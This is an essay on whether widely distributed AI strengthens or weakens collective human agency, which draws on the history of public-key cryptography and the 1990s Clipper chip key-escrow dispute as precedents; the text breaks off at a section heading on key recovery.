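# Does distributing powerful AI widely strengthen or erode collective human agency?

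## The question and how past cases can test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write software, find security flaws in it and carry out long tasks for users, and more than a billion people use chatbots built on them. People disagree about how this spread affects the public's power relative to states, companies and criminals. The disagreement is older than AI. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, call progress in computing "Janus-faced for democracy" because networked computers support the communication democracies rely on but are also among the most sophisticated instruments of coercion ever built. Stanley (2025), in *Open vs. Closed*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, asks whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, will turn out centralising like nuclear power or democratic like solar power. Stanley argues that the answer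 depends partly on how many people can train a new model and whether ordinary computers can run one.

Supporters of wide access say it protects people from concentrated power. The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) applies this claim to dissidents. A dictatorship already has investigators and publicists, and a small opposition group usually has neither, so the same tool should help the group more. The foundation concedes that dictators gain some power too.

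The opposing claim is that wide access helps attackers or leaves the strongest actors further ahead. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out other benefits of openness, such as economic growth, and allow that those might outweigh the harm. Even without misuse, the strongest actors could get further ahead, because whoever has the most computers, data and staff may get the most out of a model that everyone has.

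Both claims could be true at once, of different people or of different kinds of power. So it matters what "power" means here.

### Kinds of power and kinds of access

Collective agency is the ability of a large group of people to decide things together, carry them out, and refuse or reverse what others impose on them. It has three parts, which can all be seen in an apartment building. The power to refuse lets people block what others want to do to them, as when a resident changes the lock so that the landlord cannot walk in. The power to act lets them do things themselves, such as mending a leaking tap without waiting for a plumber. The power to decide together lets them make a choice that binds the group, as when the owners vote to replace the boiler and those who voted no must also pay their share.

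A technology can make each person in a country more capable without making the country better at governing itself, or at stopping someone else from governing it badly. Skilled people may still fail to agree on how to solve a shared problem, and protecting each person from intrusion does not solve it either.

How AI reaches people affects which of these powers they get. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the learned parameters (weights) and run or modify the model on their own machines. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall such a model after its release. Users can also get round its safeguards, either by fine-tuning (training it a little further) or by jailbreaking (writing prompts that defeat its rules). The model's permanence worries Özcan and colleagues, but it appeals to a dissident, who is safer with a model that nobody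 can switch off.

Hosted access means using a model that stays on its provider's computers. The provider can monitor what users do, refuse some requests and close accounts. A hosted model may greatly increase what someone can do while leaving them little power to refuse the company or a government that pressures it. When the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, the company disabled both models for all customers on 12 June 2026, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

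Vetted access is hosted access for approved users only. According to Mike Masnick's *export controls* coverage in Techdirt that June, Anthropic first offered its Mythos models, which are good at finding security flaws, to a set group of organisations that could use them to patch those flaws. It kept the next version, Mythos 5, for companies it had vetted beforehand, and gave everyone else Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails. Vetting is meant to get the capability to defenders before attackers have it, but it also lets a company decide who counts as a defender.

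### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, is how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, think it is sometimes more fitting to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance, because the answer depends on the attacker's goal, the form of conflict and the parties to it. Worldwide totals are therefore a suspect measure. Tabarrok, an essayist who argues that the balance rarely changes, was reassured by a graph of deaths in conflict that has no apparent long-run trend. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance.

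Shevlane and Dafoe apply the concept to a piece of knowledge. How much a published method helps an attacker depends on whether the attacker would have got it anyway, by working it out or hearing of it from other attackers. It also depends on whether the attacker can understand the method and obtain whatever else the attack requires. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

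How much defenders gain once a method is public depends partly on whether they already knew of the danger and on how many more people will now look for a fix. It also depends on whether a fix exists and, if it does, whether someone can get it to everyone who needs it.

Software does well by these tests. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. Locks do worse. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks by hand in every building that had them. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

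Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is more like the locks than the software. In one of their examples, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which can't be fixed with an update. This is a good argument about imitation, which was the main worry when they wrote. It applies less well to AI that searches programs for flaws, because they think disclosure helps defenders most in software. Even there, it helps only to the extent that people install the repairs.

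They also describe the people most affected by publication as those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have produced it. Published weights likewise matter most to those who could not have paid to train the model. Both a human-rights group and a moderately capable gang of fraudsters fit that description, so we cannot tell whom a release will help just from knowing that it will reach people in this zone.

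Garfinkel and Dafoe add a complication: the balance can move simply because both sides invest more. Their model of software flaws is small enough to work by hand. A system contains *N* flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, each searching independently. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

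min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The "min" terms just prevent either side from finding more flaws than exist. The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw. Take ten flaws and equal effort on both sides:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more openings. When both search a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker few openings. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find it again in a model of ground invasion, in which a small defending army leaves gaps along a border and a large enough one fills them.

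This result depends heavily on the two sides being equal. If the attacker finds five flaws and the defender only one, the attacker is left with 4.5 useful flaws on average. The model also allows no new flaws and treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which leaves out the repair process that Shevlane and Dafoe worry about. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, as they might if both used the same highly optimised tools. They call the short-term effect of automated flaw-hunting ambiguous. Still, if AI amounts to more searching by everybody, the public could be worse off for some years and better off later, in which case an early assessment would be wrong about the long-term effect.

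### Why encryption

A reversal of that kind is visible only over a long period, and AI's record is still short, but the record for encryption covers about fifty years. Until the 1970s, strong encryption in the United States was in practice limited to the government. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, in which a published key locks a message and a separate secret key opens it. Governments have been trying to restrain or get around the public's use of encryption since then.

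Other technologies have also spread despite resistance. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares four that people have proposed as models for governing AI.

| Technology | Is it a danger to safety or security? | Does it have both civilian and military uses? | Is it hard for newcomers to develop? | Is there something physical to control? |
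|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In the mid-1970s, scientists voluntarily halted some genetic engineering experiments and then met at Asilomar in California to agree on restrictions. That arrangement worked while the scientists shared a view of the risks, but it had weakened by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. Nuclear governance has relied on things inspectors can count or detect, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. The US government funded much of the early research on the Internet and then deliberately handed control to private bodies. One of them, the Internet Engineering Task Force, later refused a US request to alter its protocols to give the authorities access to communications.

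Encryption is the only one of the four with nothing physical to control. It consists mostly of knowledge, algorithms and software, and a file of model weights is similar in this respect. Vermeer notes that both encryption and AI have commercial and military uses, and that both raise legitimate security concerns for the US government. But encryption began as a government technology, while AI has grown up mainly in commerce, and Vermeer expects the spread of encryption to pose smaller security risks than those now discussed for AI. Training the most capable models also takes enormous resources, which looks more like the nuclear case. Vermeer therefore suggests that a nuclear style of governance may suit AI that is costly to build, very dangerous and dependent on controllable equipment, while the Asilomar style may suit AI that is dangerous but easy to get.

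Vermeer calls the governance of encryption a "cautionary tale". In the late 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, persuaded academics that some security review of their research was legitimate. Over the next two decades the agreement broke down as businesses came to need encryption and felt shut out of the decisions. In Vermeer's account, government restrictions very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users, possibly the ones who most worried the security agencies, got it anyway. There is some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors. Trust in the government fell, especially in the NSA. The rules also encouraged weakened "export-grade" encryption, which left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023, in a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

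This evidence suggests that the restrictions most harmed people who posed no threat. But that is an argument about how to govern a technology, and Vermeer does not ask whether the public gained collective agency. Encryption is also an imperfect test case for AI because it mainly adds to people's power to refuse, whereas AI mainly adds to their power to act, which fraudsters can use as readily as anyone else.

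Commentators revived the comparison in June 2026, after the order to Anthropic. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have worked far less well on intangible goods such as software than on physical ones. The company QA, in a sponsored post on the site of the professional association ISACA, notes that the United States tried for years to keep strong cryptography inside its borders and failed. QA adds that the old dispute was about whether a technology could leave the country, whereas a hosted model never has to leave, so its provider can withdraw it from everyone at once. Encryption is therefore a closer precedent for open weights than for hosted AI. Open weights were soon in dispute too. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* reports that Washington was considering closer scrutiny of Chinese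 open models, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies had published a letter against "premature restrictions".

### Four questions for each case

Although a cipher from the 1970s and a language model from 2026 have little in common technically, we can ask the same four questions about both to compare what happened when each spread.

1. **Who got the capability?** Permission to use something is only part of this. If anyone may download a model but few can afford the computers to run it, fewer people have it than the licence suggests.
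2. **Who gained which kind of power?** The possible gains are the power to refuse, to act and to decide together, and it matters against whom people can use them. Protection from a thief may be no protection from the company that supplies it.
3. **Did attack or defense gain more?** The answer needs a date, since the balance may reverse as both sides invest. It also has to count the defenders who actually installed a fix, which may be far fewer than those who could have.
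4. **What did states do next?** A government that loses one means of control can look for another. After the United States dismantled most of its export restrictions on encryption, Vermeer notes, it went on pursuing its security interests by other means, and attempts to put hidden weaknesses into encryption standards were among them.

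## The publication of public-key cryptography, 1976 to 1982

Before 1976, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, which the sender used to scramble the message and the receiver used to unscramble it. They could not send the key over the line they were trying to protect, because an eavesdropper would copy it, so they sent it ahead by courier or registered mail. This suited armies and embassies, which knew their correspondents in advance, but Diffie and Hellman (1976) pointed out in *New Directions in Cryptography* that strangers in business often need to talk privately and will not wait for a courier. The number of keys was also a problem, because a network of *n* people contains (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs. For every pair to have its own key, 1,000 users would need 499,500 keys.

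### How strangers can agree on a secret

Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford University, and his student Whitfield Diffie found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. It relies on a calculation that seems hard to reverse, which is to raise a number to some power, divide the result by a prime number and keep only the remainder. A computer does this quickly even for enormous numbers, but working back from the remainder to the power, which mathematicians call finding a discrete logarithm, seems to take vastly longer.

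The exchange is easy to follow with small numbers. "Mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. Alice and Bob agree openly on a prime, *p* = 23, and a base, *g* = 5.
2. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She works out 5⁶ mod 23, which is 8, and sends Bob the 8.
3. Bob picks a secret number, 15. He works out 5¹⁵ mod 23, which is 19, and sends Alice the 19.
4. Alice raises Bob's number to her own secret power: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2.
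5. Bob does the same with Alice's number: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

Both get 2 because each has in effect computed 5 to the power 6 × 15. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but neither secret number. With a prime this small she could try all 22 possible powers, so real users choose primes hundreds of digits long. They then use the shared number as the key to an ordinary cipher.

Diffie and Hellman imagined a public directory in which each user would post a number like Alice's 8 beside a name and address. They warned that the directory needed protection from tampering, since a criminal who replaced Bob's entry with his own could read messages meant for Bob. Users no longer need a courier, but they still depend on whoever protects the directory.

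Their paper also described a system with separate keys for locking and unlocking, but they had no practical example and called the problem "still largely open". In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supplied one, now known as RSA. The user multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, which anyone can use to lock a message. Unlocking takes a number that is easy to work out only for someone who knows the two primes. In a toy version with the primes 3 and 11, the user publishes 33 and the locking power 3. A sender turns the message 4 into 4³ mod 33, which is 31. The user, who knows the primes, works out that the unlocking power is 7 and recovers the message, since 31⁷ mod 33 is 4. RSA also provides signatures. If the user applies the secret power to a contract, anyone can check the result with the public one, but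 nobody else could have produced it. People who had never met could therefore sign agreements as well as keep secrets, which added to their ability to act.

### Why the mathematics favoured defenders

Defenders have a lasting advantage because a longer prime adds far more work for an eavesdropper than for a user. Diffie and Hellman calculated that with a prime of *b* bits (binary digits) a user needs at most 2*b* multiplications, and they assumed that an eavesdropper needs about 2 to the power *b*/2 operations. At 200 bits, that is 400 multiplications for the user and about 10³⁰ operations for the eavesdropper. Doubling the length to 400 bits doubles the user's work but raises the eavesdropper's to about 10⁶⁰. Ralph Merkle, working independently on the same problem, had a scheme in which the attacker's work grew only as the square of the users' work. Diffie and Hellman thought the resulting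 advantage, about 10,000 to 1 in practice, was too small for most purposes.

With a cipher like this one, extra effort by both sides helps the defender from the start, unlike in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, where it helps the attacker first and the defender only later.

All of this depends on the attacker having no shortcut, which nobody has proved. Diffie and Hellman wrote that a sufficiently fast way of finding discrete logarithms would break their system, and that they could not prove the system safe even if logarithms are hard to find. Their estimate of the attacker's work was too high. Mathematicians found much better methods, and a 200-bit prime is no longer secure. Users moved to primes of 2,048 bits or more, which required little extra computation. But longer keys would not protect against a large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do certain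 calculations far faster. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that such a machine could efficiently find both discrete logarithms and the prime factors of RSA's published numbers. Nobody has yet built one large enough, but the threat is the reason for "post-quantum" cryptography, which rests on different mathematical problems.

### What AI found in 2026

No one has proved that those newer problems are hard either, and in 2026 AI systems began testing them. On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The main post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rely on lattices with extra structure. One result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems, when they are large enough, much faster than experts had thought possible.

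A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that this did not come close to breaking the standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions this way. The best older attacks need vastly less computation but are also far out of reach. The algorithm does weaken the defender's advantage in scaling, because security would grow much more slowly than experts had believed if users enlarged each structured piece of such a system. The NIST standards instead get stronger by adding pieces of a fixed size, so the speed-up does not apply directly to them.

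The panel still expects someone to improve the attack soon. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, choosing the highest security level that each use allows, and combining ciphers based on different mathematics. Some results favoured defenders. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and other results in the set strengthened the case for the less efficient lattices that lack the extra structure. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but told organisations to adopt them faster.

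On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of a separate set of findings, still unpublished, affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to accelerate their move to post-quantum encryption at once. Three days later Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and have moved the replacement of their own encryption, which had been several years away,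 to the first half of 2027.

They did not name the ciphers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected unconfirmed claims from well-placed people. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the findings affect both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which adapts the Diffie-Hellman exchange to points on a curve. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer might be able to attack the common 256-bit curves. If so, this would be the kind of shortcut Diffie and Hellman worried about, though perhaps a partial one. The NSA also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet, so it apparently still expects longer keys to protect them for a while.

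Switching ciphers has its own risks. The NSA's advice to move rapidly to post-quantum cryptography surprised Schneier (2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*) because the replacement ciphers are all relatively new, and cryptographers trust a cipher mainly because it has survived years of attack. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and a new cipher cannot protect those copies.

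### The struggle over publication

The NSA had wanted a say over such discoveries from the beginning. According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secret material but still regarded their technique as classified.

Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis argued in 1970 that people could communicate secretly without sharing a key beforehand. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised the equivalent of RSA in 1973, and by 1974 Malcolm Williamson had found what is now called the Diffie-Hellman exchange. GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997, but outsiders worked out Ellis's idea for themselves about six years after he did. Merkle was also pursuing his own version, so suppressing Diffie and Hellman's paper would probably have kept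 the idea from the public only a little longer.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work, warning that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under arms-export law. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," he concluded. Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a paper for a National Academies panel, reports that a Senate committee found he had written on his own initiative.

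Hellman took the letter seriously and consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. In a memo to Schwartz, Hellman conceded that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too and that weak commercial encryption was itself a threat to national security. Schwartz concluded that publishing was legal and said Stanford would defend Hellman in court, but if Hellman lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you." Merkle and another student, Stephen Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Schwartz advised against it because the university might find it harder to justify paying a student's legal bills. Hellman presented the papers while the two students stood on stage with him, and the government took no action.

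In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order came from the NSA, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The Patent Office did not tell Davida why it had issued the order, when it would end or how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler received a similar order. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' that October.

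Research funding gave the government a less public means of control. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic research, agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but refused to accept negative reviews without reasons. This did not filter proposals very well. The NSA had approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA because, according to its internal history, the proposal was too general for the agency to "spot the threat". In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Rivest and Adleman and suggested that it might fund them itself. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would be classified. The NSF did fund him, on condition that he report any potentially classifiable results and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to that wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest.

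Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in the week of Meyer's letter, first hoped for a law restricting cryptographic research. The internal history calls his bill "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted fewer military controls on trade. In 1979 Inman made a public appeal, an unusual step for the head of such a secretive agency. He warned that unrestrained publication could damage American intelligence and asked academics to discuss some limits. He also denied that the NSA had tampered with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government-approved cipher of the older, shared-key kind. Declassified documents have since shown this denial to be misleading at best. As Corrigan-Gibbs recounts, the NSA had pressed IBM, the cipher's designer, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker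 must try, so losing eight bits made the cipher 256 times easier to search.

The appeal led to an agreement. A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's general counsel, first considered compulsory review of papers before publication. It rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary scheme. Authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and could take disputes to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or comply. Davida, the only member to dissent, thought that voluntary review might become compulsory and that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems.

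By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which Wallerstein says it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The low number may mean that most of the research was harmless, but review was voluntary, and authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The scheme could work partly because the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. It lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

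In December 2026 the NSA was considering something stricter for AI companies. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, describes proposals for security clearances and for giving the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused code-breaking research at the NSA's request. Soghoian thinks stopping the labs is unwise and will not work. The agency has a better argument than it had in 1977, because Diffie and Hellman had published a way to protect messages, whereas the AI companies have found ways to attack encryption. Publishing an attack before people can replace the cipher mostly helps attackers. But the agency also has much more leverage. In the 1970s anyone with the right training could continue the work on paper, whereas the strongest AI models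 now belong to a few companies, and a request was apparently enough to stop them.

### Who gained at first

Academics gained first, by keeping their freedom to publish. They could refuse the NSA without relying on encryption, because a university was willing to defend them, newspapers took their side and the Constitution protected speech.

Diffie and Hellman had written with business in mind, citing cash dispensers and contracts as uses. But banks adopted DES, which still required a shared key, and the NSA had helped decide how strong it would be. Inman later said the aim was encryption strong enough to protect individuals and companies from competitors, but not from a country determined to break it. Encryption at that level gave banks the power to keep their data from thieves, but not from intelligence agencies.

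Ordinary people gained almost nothing in these years, although the knowledge was freely available. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, its inventors received 7,000 requests for their technical report. But few people owned a computer, and fewer had anyone to send an encrypted message to. In June 1981, *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the US Commerce Department, still described public-key systems as an "emerging potential". Inman had expected foreign governments and companies to adopt the new ciphers quickly, but recalled that the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared because "there was no demand". The first public-key program that many private individuals used, PGP, appeared in 1991. Most people got strong encryption for their messages only when phone and messaging companies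 switched it on in the 2010s, nearly forty years after the Stanford paper.

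## The Clipper chip and key escrow in the 1990s

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone who had a matching one. It used the DES cipher, which has a 56-bit key. US officials worried that criminals would buy it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device* that the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement cipher system that let the authorities decrypt calls. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by agreeing to buy many of the modified devices. In a February 1993 briefing to the White House, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) put the order at 9,000 units for about $9 million (Sessions, 1993). AT&T quickly recalled the DES model, so the policy's first effect on the public was the loss of a phone encryption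 device to which the government had no key.

President Clinton announced the Clipper chip plan on 16 April 1993. According to the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the chip would protect private calls and company secrets while still letting the police carry out lawful wiretaps. The chip used key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the decryption key so that authorities can read messages when authorised.

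According to the National Academies, officials saw only two alternatives to escrow: do nothing and risk losing wiretaps, or promote weak encryption and leave everyone's secrets poorly protected. They hoped escrow would satisfy legitimate users well enough that demand for encryption without it would shrink.

### How the chip worked

Each chip contained a secret cipher called Skipjack, which used 80-bit keys. It also contained a "unit key" of its own, which the manufacturer set and nobody could change afterwards. A call went like this:

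1. The two phones agree on a fresh key for the call, the session key, through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each phone displays four characters derived from that key, and the callers can read them aloud to check that nobody has got between them.
2. The chips scramble the conversation with Skipjack and the session key.
3. The chip also sends a "law enforcement access field". This contains the session key, locked with the unit key, and the chip's serial number. The chip locks the whole field with a "family key" that is the same in every chip.
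4. Police tapping the line use the family key to read the serial number. They take it, with a court order, to two escrow agencies, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury.
5. Each agency gives them its part of the unit key. The police combine the parts, unlock the session key and can then hear both sides of the call.

The government divided each unit key so that no single agency could use it. A standard way to do this is the exclusive-or, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Here is an example with a four-digit key:

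| | Digits |
|---|---|
| First agency's part | 0110 |
| Second agency's part | 1101 |
| The chip's key | 1011 |

Someone who steals 0110 learns nothing about the key, because the missing part could be any of 16 numbers and each would produce a different one of the 16 possible keys. If the designers had cut 1011 in half instead, a thief who got the "10" would have had only four keys left to try. With an 80-bit key, a thief who has one part still faces all 2⁸⁰ possibilities, whereas half the digits would leave 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, which a computer can search.

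Splitting the keys protected them in storage. But once the police had combined the parts, they held a key that could decrypt any call to or from that phone, including calls outside the period the judge had approved. Only the rules, and officials' compliance with them, kept the police within the terms of the court order.

### The case for Clipper

The government's case was better than its later reputation suggests. Most people's calls had almost no protection from eavesdroppers in 1993, and the chip would have given them substantial protection. Its 80-bit key had nearly 17 million times as many possible values as a 56-bit key. The National Academies criticised the treatment of escrowed encryption as weak encryption, because its designers meant it to be very strong against everyone without authorised access. Inman had wanted civilian ciphers that would stop a competitor but not a determined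 country, whereas Clipper was meant to stop both, except for the US government acting under its own laws.

The White House also stressed that the chip gave the police no new legal powers. They would still need authority to tap the line, normally a court order, and would then have to satisfy two separate key custodians. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's general counsel, recalled Vice President Al Gore saying that every other option required unsatisfying compromises, whereas key escrow "elegantly addresses the issue". Baker's account appears in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin's study of why the policy failed.

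Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was a prominent defender of the plan outside government. She was one of the experts officials allowed to examine Skipjack, and in February 1994 she told critics that the reviewers had found it very strong (Denning, 1994). They had not finished reviewing the escrow arrangements, but she expected these to protect the stored keys extremely well. She thought it would be "folly" to let technology end electronic surveillance, and safer to build access in and control it with laws and procedures.

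Denning also addressed the objection that criminals would avoid the chip. In a 1994 article quoted in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions, she conceded that they might. But companies might want escrow in case they lost their own keys, manufacturers might like its advantages for export, and the government would be ordering escrowed products. If most phones came to have escrow, criminals might use it too, because it was easy to get and they needed to talk to everyone else. This was a sensible argument about how people choose telephones, but it depended on escrow becoming the normal kind of encryption, because if only a minority of phones had it, anyone with something to hide could easily choose another.

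### The case against

Critics distrusted a cipher they could not examine. The White House said it had to keep Skipjack classified to protect the escrow system, presumably because anyone who knew the cipher could have built a phone that used it without the access field. Outside reviewers found no shortcut for breaking Skipjack, but the National Academies note that the reviewers had limited time and resources. All of them had security clearances, so the public had to trust people the government had chosen. The NSA, which had designed the system, had already misled the public about its part in DES. Secrecy also required sealing the cipher inside a tamper-resistant chip, which cost money, while anyone could copy PGP for free.

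Foreign customers had even less reason to buy Clipper equipment, because the US government would hold the keys to it. Time's *Who Should Keep the Keys?* (1994) listed their likely refusal among the main complaints about the chip. The NSA told the National Academies that it would seek escrowed keys only for "legitimate foreign intelligence targets", but a foreign company or ministry could be one of those targets.

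The stored keys were a danger. The FBI had acknowledged in its own briefing that anyone who obtained the list of chip keys could listen in on any device with a Clipper chip without permission. It said the procedures had to be flawless and also had to "create a strong perception" that they were. Splitting the keys between two agencies made theft harder, since a thief would have to steal from both, but it gave no protection against a government that controlled both agencies.

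Philip Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, described this fear to the US Senate in 1996. He said that democracies sometimes elect very bad people and normally have ways to remove them. But a government that could watch everyone who opposed it might be able to prevent its own removal, and "could very well be the last government we ever elect." Clipper alone would not have created such a government, since it covered telephone calls and somebody still had to tap the line. Zimmermann was worried about what a later government would inherit. Officials can ignore or rewrite the rules on access fairly quickly, but replacing millions of telephones takes years. In his argument, people's ability to refuse surveillance also protects their ability to decide together, because those who want to remove a government must be able to organise without it listening.

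The White House presented the scheme as voluntary. When asked whether it would restrict stronger encryption if the plan failed, it called this "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. It said it was not proposing to prohibit encryption outright, but nor was it saying that every American was entitled to an "unbreakable" commercial product. The MIT course page *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)* recounts that the FBI had concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if the government outlawed the alternatives. In 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained documents showing this. Throughout 1994 the administration had assured people that it had no plans for domestic controls. The FBI was probably right about what the scheme needed, which made those assurances harder to believe.

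Blaze showed in 1994 that the chip could not reliably enforce escrow, and The New York Times (1994) reported the finding that June. In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, NIST conceded that a user could defeat the access feature with enough effort. NIST also pointed out that Blaze had not found a way for outsiders to listen to calls, and that people who wanted to avoid escrow would find it simpler to use a device without it. Both points were correct, but critics had been making the second one for a year.

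### Sales and opinion

The government adopted the chip's design as a federal standard in February 1994. Federal agencies could choose whether to use it, and the standard had no legal force for anyone else. Only AT&T ever sold a product based on it. According to the National Academies, AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its encrypting devices by early 1996, counting models with and without the chip. The US government was the main buyer of the Clipper-only model. If it bought all 9,000 devices that the FBI had planned to buy, it accounted for between 60% and 90% of those sales. Blaze recalls that most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

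These figures show that the policy failed, but they are weaker evidence that buyers objected to escrow. The devices cost more than $1,000 each, and a buyer could use one only with someone who also owned one. AT&T also sold models without escrow, and few people bought those either. One, built for export, had a 40-bit cipher that Blaze heard was embarrassingly weak.

Polling gives more direct evidence. In a survey of 1,000 Americans commissioned by Time and CNN in early 1994, two-thirds said that protecting the privacy of phone calls mattered more than preserving police wiretaps, and 80% opposed the Clipper chip after the pollsters described it. Many were probably hearing of it for the first time, so the 80% may partly reflect the pollsters' description. The two-thirds figure suggests that the opposition went beyond computer specialists.

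### From key escrow to key recovery

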